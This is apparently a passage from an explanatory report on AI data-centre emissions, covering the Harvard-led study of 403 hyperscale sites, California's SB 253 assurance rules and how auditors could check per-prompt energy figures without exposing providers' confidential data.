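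A company can also hire a power company to own and run the turbines. The electricity then counts as purchased, and certificates from a distant solar farm may let the company report no emissions from it, even though a turbine next to the servers is burning gas. Hourly matching would remove much of this discrepancy, because solar certificates could then cover only daytime use. For a developer that rents the computing, the emissions may instead fall under Scope 3.

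Methane leaks from wells and pipelines count as Scope 3 no matter who runs the turbines, so a company that reports only Scopes 1 and 2 leaves them out.

Developers won't build all 177 gigawatts, and some plants will run only part of the time. If they built a third of that and ran it at 60 percent of capacity, the plants would generate about 310 terawatt-hours a year and emit roughly 200 million tonnes at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* (Feldscher, 2026) likewise reports that sites under construction in the US could cause hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years.

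### The Harvard-led study of American data centres

In November 2026 *Nature Sustainability* published the first study to estimate the emissions of large American data centres site by site. It covers 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest class, from May 2024 to April 2025. According to its senior author, the Harvard biostatistician Francesca Dominici, they caused about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, with a range of 21 to 31 million. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) compares this with Denmark's emissions. Fossil fuels supplied about 54 percent of the data centres' electricity.

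Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided using the companies' own sustainability reports in their June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. They started with a commercial list of 675 sites and used satellite images and maps of building outlines to confirm and measure 403 of them. For nearly all of these, the list gave the maximum power the site could draw.

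The researchers multiplied that maximum power by the hours in a year and by the share of it that a site uses on average. This share is well below 100 percent because operators build in spare capacity for hot days and future servers. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact figure, so the researchers tried four values between 48 and 70 percent and took 58 percent as their central case. In that case, a 40-megawatt data centre would use about 203 gigawatt-hours a year.

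To calculate emissions, the researchers divided each site's electricity use among the power plants in its grid region in proportion to how much each plant generated. This method is location-based, so it ignores clean-power contracts. It also uses yearly averages, so it misses variation within the year, such as the difference between a hot afternoon and a windy night.

### Why the total fell from 52 million tonnes

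An earlier preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, February 2026), put the total for the same 403 sites and year twice as high, at more than 52 million tonnes.

| Version | Electricity | Emissions per kilowatt-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 preprint | 93.7 TWh | 561 grams | More than 52 million tonnes |
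| June 2026 preprint | 81.8 TWh | 545 grams | 44.6 million tonnes |
| Published study, November 2026 | 82 TWh | 313 grams (calculated from the total) | 25.7 million tonnes |

The February version assumed that sites used 66.3 percent of their maximum power. Lowering this to 58 percent cut the total to 46 million tonnes, and newer government data on power plants cut it to 44.6 million. The last and largest reduction, to 25.7 million, must come from a lower emissions rate, because the electricity use hardly changed.

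The likely reason is that the preprints applied the emissions rate of fuel-burning plants to all the electricity, including the nuclear and renewable part. The June preprint calls some of its regional rates "combustion" rates. It gives 535 grams per kilowatt-hour for PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, but reports that coal supplied only 13.8 percent of the power there and gas 45.5 percent. With typical emissions of about 1,000 grams for coal and 430 for gas, that mix would average roughly 330 grams. The researchers have not given this explanation. It is inferred from the numbers, but it fits the size of the correction well.

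The correction also reverses one of the preprints' main findings. In June, Guidi and colleagues wrote that the data centres' electricity was 48 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average, and that 90 percent of their demand was in regions above that average. The published total implies that their electricity was about 15 percent less carbon-intensive than average. Dominici now puts only about a quarter of the demand in regions above the average. Articles that still say data centres cluster on unusually carbon-intensive grids may be relying on the old numbers.

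### How much the study misses

The 272 sites that the researchers left out are the main reason to think the total is too low. Emily Atkin, who writes the newsletter Heated, called the total "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount", although she gave the study's estimate as 31 million tonnes, which is the top of its range.

The June preprint allows a rough correction for the missing sites. Drawing on a report by the International Energy Agency, it estimates that all American hyperscale data centres used 120 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. The 403 sites would then account for about 68 percent of that. If the missing sites use similar grids, total emissions would be around 38 million tonnes, about 50 percent more than the published figure. The researchers decline to call their own result a minimum, because they may also have overestimated how intensively the sites run.

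The study ended in April 2025, before many of the largest AI data centres opened, so it provides little information about emissions in 2026.

A worldwide estimate gives a similar emissions rate. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, from Germany's Öko-Institut, estimates that the world's data centres used at least 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and caused emissions of at least 170 million tonnes of CO2e, or about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. The institute also disregards green-power certificates, which it considers insufficient to guarantee a clean supply.

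### What outside estimates can check

Estimates like these can show whether a company's location-based figure is plausible. Dividing Google's 15 million tonnes by its 44 terawatt-hours gives about 340 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is between the Harvard-led study's 313 and the American average of 369. If Google had reported 3 million tonnes for the same electricity, the result would be 68 grams, which would need an explanation, such as a large share of data centres on very clean grids.

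The check is less precise for a single site. At 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 40-megawatt data centre would cause between 53,000 and 77,000 tonnes of emissions a year, depending on which of the four load assumptions is right. An operator that reported 20,000 tonnes would have to explain the gap, but an outsider could not tell whether 60,000 or 70,000 was correct.

To confirm a market-based figure, a reader would need the company's contracts and certificates rather than grid data, and proof that nobody else had claimed the same megawatt-hours.

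The public also cannot use the Harvard-led study to add up the emissions of one company's sites. The researchers got the facility data under an agreement that prevents them from releasing it, though their code and regional totals are public. They could not separate AI from other computing either. The method assigns every data centre the average carbon intensity of its grid region, so it would give the wrong emissions for a site such as Colossus that runs on its own gas turbines.

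## Having the figures audited

An auditor with access to a provider's meters, contracts and logs can check figures that outsiders can only estimate. The largest AI companies pay for such checks on their yearly emissions totals, usually at the less demanding of two levels. Checks on AI figures are much rarer. Two consultancies reviewed Mistral's study, but the public can't see what they examined, and nobody outside Google has verified its figure for a Gemini prompt.

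### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is an independent check of reported figures. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) distinguishes two levels. Reasonable assurance gives the same high confidence as an audit of a company's financial accounts. The auditor states an opinion that the company prepared its figures correctly in all important respects. Limited assurance involves less testing and gives substantially less confidence. The auditor reports only whether they found anything to suggest the figures are wrong.

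Suppose a developer reports the electricity use of 40 data centres. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the staff who compiled the figures, look for unusual changes from the previous year and trace a few totals back to utility bills. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would trace many more totals to bills and test the systems that collect the data.

At either level, the auditor looks for errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions. A common threshold in emissions work is 5 percent of the total. Five percent of Google's headline total of 14.5 million tonnes is 725,000 tonnes, about 35 times the footprint that Mistral published for Large 2. At that threshold, an auditor could approve Google's total even if the company had left out a model with a footprint as large as Large 2's.

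Firms that check emissions mostly use one of three international standards. ISAE 3410 was written for greenhouse gas reports. ISSA 5000, which covers all kinds of sustainability information, replaces it on 15 December 2026. Accountants and other specialists can use ISSA 5000 if they follow strict rules on ethics and quality control. ISO 14064-3 is more common among engineering and certification firms and also covers product footprints.

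A provider could have a per-prompt figure checked under ISSA 5000 or ISO 14064-3, but the auditor would judge it against the provider's chosen method. If that method called for a median, a correctly calculated median could pass even if the mean were four times as high. The IAASB does require the method to be neutral and complete, so a strict auditor might refuse to approve a median published alone.

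### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 219* (2024), which amended SB 253, requires limited assurance of Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. Scope 3 emissions would need limited assurance from 2030. The auditor must be independent of the company and experienced in measuring or checking emissions.

But companies didn't need assurance in the first year, as the California Air Resources Board's *SB 253 Public Workshop* (2026) confirms. Companies that already had an assurance report were supposed to submit it, according to Deloitte. The first Californian figures from OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX may therefore be unchecked by any outside firm.

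CARB plans to require limited assurance from 2027. Its staff put the ongoing cost at about $55,000 a year per company, or less than 0.006 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. They adapted that estimate from work on the abandoned federal climate rule. A developer that leases dozens of data centres could pay much more, because the auditor would need evidence from many landlords.

CARB proposes to accept five standards: ISSA 5000, ISO 14064-3, AA1000 and an American accounting standard, plus ISAE 3410 for work that begins before 15 December 2026. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that CARB asked for comments on whether these give comparable confidence and whether companies should have to change auditors periodically. These questions matter because two AI companies could each advertise "limited assurance" after quite different checks.

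The assurance rule for Scope 3 has nothing to apply to while the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, and the rule for Scopes 1 and 2 will also lapse if the courts strike down the rest of SB 253. WilmerHale still advises companies to document their Scope 1 and 2 data carefully, since the court upheld those requirements because the figures are factual.

### What the large companies have had checked

*The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026*, from the University of California, Los Angeles (Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues, 2026), found that 71 percent of S&P 500 companies now claim some outside assurance of their sustainability reports. About 23 percent of those companies don't name the firm that did the work, so readers can't tell whether it was independent, which standard it used or which figures it checked. California's law would fix this for the emissions it covers by requiring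 companies to give CARB the complete assurance report, including the auditor's name.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have all used outside firms to check their figures. In reports published up to 2025, the accounting firm EY reviewed selected figures for Google, Deloitte did the same for Microsoft, and the environmental consultancy Apex verified Amazon's carbon footprint. These checks, and the one on Meta's inventory, provided limited assurance of company-wide figures. The firm and the list of checked figures can change every year, so readers can use the assurance statement for a 2026 report to see whether a particular number was checked.

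These checks couldn't cover a company's total emissions from AI, because none of the four inventories has a separate line for AI. For example, assurance of Microsoft's total doesn't give a customer any information about the emissions from using Copilot, its AI assistant.

Companies also decide which Scope 3 emissions to report, and therefore which ones an auditor sees. Delmas and colleagues found that companies tend to report the categories that are easiest to measure instead of the largest ones. In communication services, the sector that includes Google and Meta, 42 percent of companies report emissions from business travel and 37 percent report those from purchased goods and services. (The study's summary says that the first rate is roughly twice the second, but its own figures show a much smaller gap.)

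The pattern is clearer in an earlier survey by Delmas's group, which CARB used in its slides. Of 497 large companies, 47.5 percent reported emissions from business travel, 32.6 percent from capital goods and 16.3 percent from assets they lease from others. For an AI company, capital goods include servers, and leased assets can include whole data centres. Many companies lease very little, which explains part of the difference. CARB then chose the five most commonly reported categories for the first year of Scope 3 reporting. If the court had allowed this, an AI company would have had to report emissions from its employees' commuting but not from the manufacture of the servers it bought.

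### What "audited" means for Mistral

Mistral said that Resilio and Hubblo, two consultancies that assess the environmental impact of digital technology, peer-reviewed its study. Carbone 4, which did the calculations, thanks the two firms for their "independent audit". Peer review and audit are normally different checks.

In peer review, experts picked by a journal's editor judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusions, often without seeing the raw data. An audit tests the figures against evidence such as bills and meter readings. The IAASB notes that "audit" ordinarily refers to financial accounts, where it implies reasonable assurance.

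Lifecycle assessments have their own kind of check, called critical review. Under ISO 14044, as summarised by Pålsson, in *Critical review*, the reviewers make sure that:

- the methods follow the standard
- the methods are scientifically and technically valid
- the data suit the purpose of the study
- the conclusions reflect the study's limits
- the report is transparent and consistent

The reviewers may accept an assumed server life of four years as reasonable without inspecting any servers. ISO 14071 (ISO, 2024) sets out the procedure and includes a template for the review report and an example of how reviewers can declare their independence and qualifications. The standard makes each reviewer personally responsible for the work instead of requiring accreditation.

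A critical review is compulsory for a company that claims its product beats a competitor's. Mistral made no such claim, so its review was probably voluntary, and it deserves credit for that. But neither Mistral nor Carbone 4 has said which standard Resilio and Hubblo followed, whether they saw electricity bills or what they concluded, and the full study isn't public. The review makes serious mistakes in the method less likely, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the 20,400 tonnes against Mistral's records. Mistral could clear up much of this by publishing the reviewers' statement, even if it kept the rest of the study private.

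No outside party has reviewed Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt. One input, the average emissions per kilowatt-hour, has probably been partly checked, because it depends on company-wide electricity and emissions totals of the kind EY reviews. EY's review did not cover the number of prompts, the choice of the median or the division of energy among models.

### Following an auditor through one prompt

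Suppose a provider reports 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, based on a machine that answers 440,000 prompts a day and uses 105.6 kilowatt-hours, including cooling. The auditor first checks the electricity by comparing readings from power sensors in the machines with the utility's bill, which gives an independent total for the site. If the sensors add up to 9 gigawatt-hours in a month and the provider claims a PUE of 1.1, the bill should show about 9.9 gigawatt-hours. A bill for 10.4 would leave a 5 percent gap to explain.

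Good meters can keep the error in the energy figure to a few percent. The error is larger if the provider measures only the GPUs and estimates the rest, as the Olmo team did when it multiplied its GPU readings by 1.74. If the true factor were 1.5, the energy figure would fall by 14 percent, and if it were 2, the figure would rise by 15 percent.

Next, the auditor counts the prompts, which server logs make nearly exact once the provider has defined a prompt. If each user instruction triggers an average of 1.5 model calls and the provider counts calls, the same machine handles 660,000 "prompts" at 0.16 watt-hours each. The auditor also has to check whether the count includes blocked requests and tests by the provider's own staff. For a median like Google's, the auditor would need the number of prompts and the average energy per prompt for every model, which are among the provider's most sensitive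 data.

Many machines serve several products. Suppose one runs a chatbot and a coding tool, and the chatbot takes half of the chips' time but produces 70 percent of the tokens. The figure for each chatbot prompt is 0.12 watt-hours if the provider divides the machine's energy by time and 0.17 if it divides by tokens. The auditor can confirm both shares from the machine's records, but can't say which is the true one. The energy of spare machines is even harder to divide, because records may not show which product they were kept for.

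For the hardware, purchase records show how many servers the provider bought, and its asset register shows how long it keeps them. But the emissions from making the servers occur at suppliers, and the auditor is unlikely to be able to inspect a chip factory. Published estimates of the emissions from making an H100 GPU, spread over four years, range from 4.7 to 13 grams per hour of use. Google doesn't use H100s for Gemini, but if the emissions from making its hardware were three times its estimate, the total for a median prompt would rise by about 60 percent, from 0.033 grams to 0.053.

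The last items to audit are the electricity contracts. Official registries record who has used each clean-power certificate, so the auditor can confirm the quantity almost exactly. But the provider decides which products to assign the certificates to. Suppose it uses 10 terawatt-hours on a grid that emits 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, and holds certificates for 7. If it spreads them evenly, its reported emissions are 111 grams per kilowatt-hour for every product. If its chatbot uses 1 terawatt-hour and gets certificates first, the reported figure is zero for the chatbot and 123 grams for everything else. An auditor who looks only at the chatbot could miss the increase in the other products' figures.

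The largest differences in this example come from the provider's choices, not from inaccurate meters, so an assurance statement is much more useful if it lists those choices. CARB has proposed a similar rule for company totals. It would require companies to disclose their methods, explain how they filled gaps in the data and assess the uncertainty in their figures, according to Ropes & Gray's *CARB Fleshes Out Proposed SB 253 GHG Emissions Reporting and Assurance Requirements* (2026). No law requires this for per-prompt figures.

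### Checking figures without revealing secrets

Several kinds of check would reduce the risk that rivals learn how much customers use a service.

| Check | Cost to the provider | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential access for an auditor | Fees, staff time and some risk of leaks | Readers can't repeat the check |
| Confidential access for a regulator | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Readers may not learn the result |
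| Publishing a range | Little money, but rivals learn the rough size of the service | Changes within the range |
| Outside tests on set tasks | Computing time and engineers' help | Everyday use, idle machines and training |
| Fixed rules for restating past figures | Keeping old data and recalculating | Whether the original figure was right |

Confidential access allows the most thorough check. Suppose a provider publishes a mean of 0.9 watt-hours per prompt and privately shows the auditor that it answered 2 trillion prompts. The service should then have used 1.8 terawatt-hours. If the metered energy matches, the auditor can confirm the mean without revealing the number of prompts.

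The provider chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Deloitte says CARB wants auditors who, among other things, "do not advise and then review your own work". Such auditors could be hard to find in AI, where few firms understand both large computing systems and carbon accounting. A regulator does not have this conflict. But the EU's AI Office must keep the energy figures it receives confidential, so customers would benefit only if it could at least announce whether the figures were plausible.

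A provider can easily hide the exact number of prompts by publishing its total energy use as a range. If it published 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and a total of between 0.3 and 1 terawatt-hours, a rival could estimate only that it had handled between 1.3 and 4.2 trillion prompts. But the service's energy use could then triple without leaving the range, so readers would learn very little about whether emissions were rising. Narrower ranges would help, particularly if an auditor confirmed them.

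Tests on set tasks make models easier to compare. The AI Energy Score runs such tests on open models, but the developer of a closed model runs the test itself, so an independent witness would make the result more convincing. A tester who only sends prompts to a live service can't measure the electricity it uses. And if the provider knows which prompts are tests, it could send them to its most efficient machines. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A better test would send prompts from ordinary accounts at random times and let an auditor read the power records afterwards.

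Rules for restating past figures are meant to keep a change of method from looking like a cut in emissions. Under CARB's proposal, a company's first report sets its base year. If later changes in its structure or methods would alter the base-year total by more than 5 percent, the company must recalculate the affected years and explain why. A developer whose Scope 2 total doubled only because it replaced a cloud contract with a lease would probably have to restate the first year at the higher level, so readers would see that its emissions hadn't really grown.

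Providers could apply the same rule to prompts. Suppose a response causes 0.30 grams of CO2e, of which 0.09 grams come from making the hardware. If the provider starts assuming that its servers last six years instead of four, the hardware's share falls to 0.06 grams and the total to 0.27. Only the assumption has changed, so the provider should restate last year's figure as 0.27 too. If it switched to a more efficient model instead, last year's figure should stay at 0.30, because emissions per response would actually have fallen.
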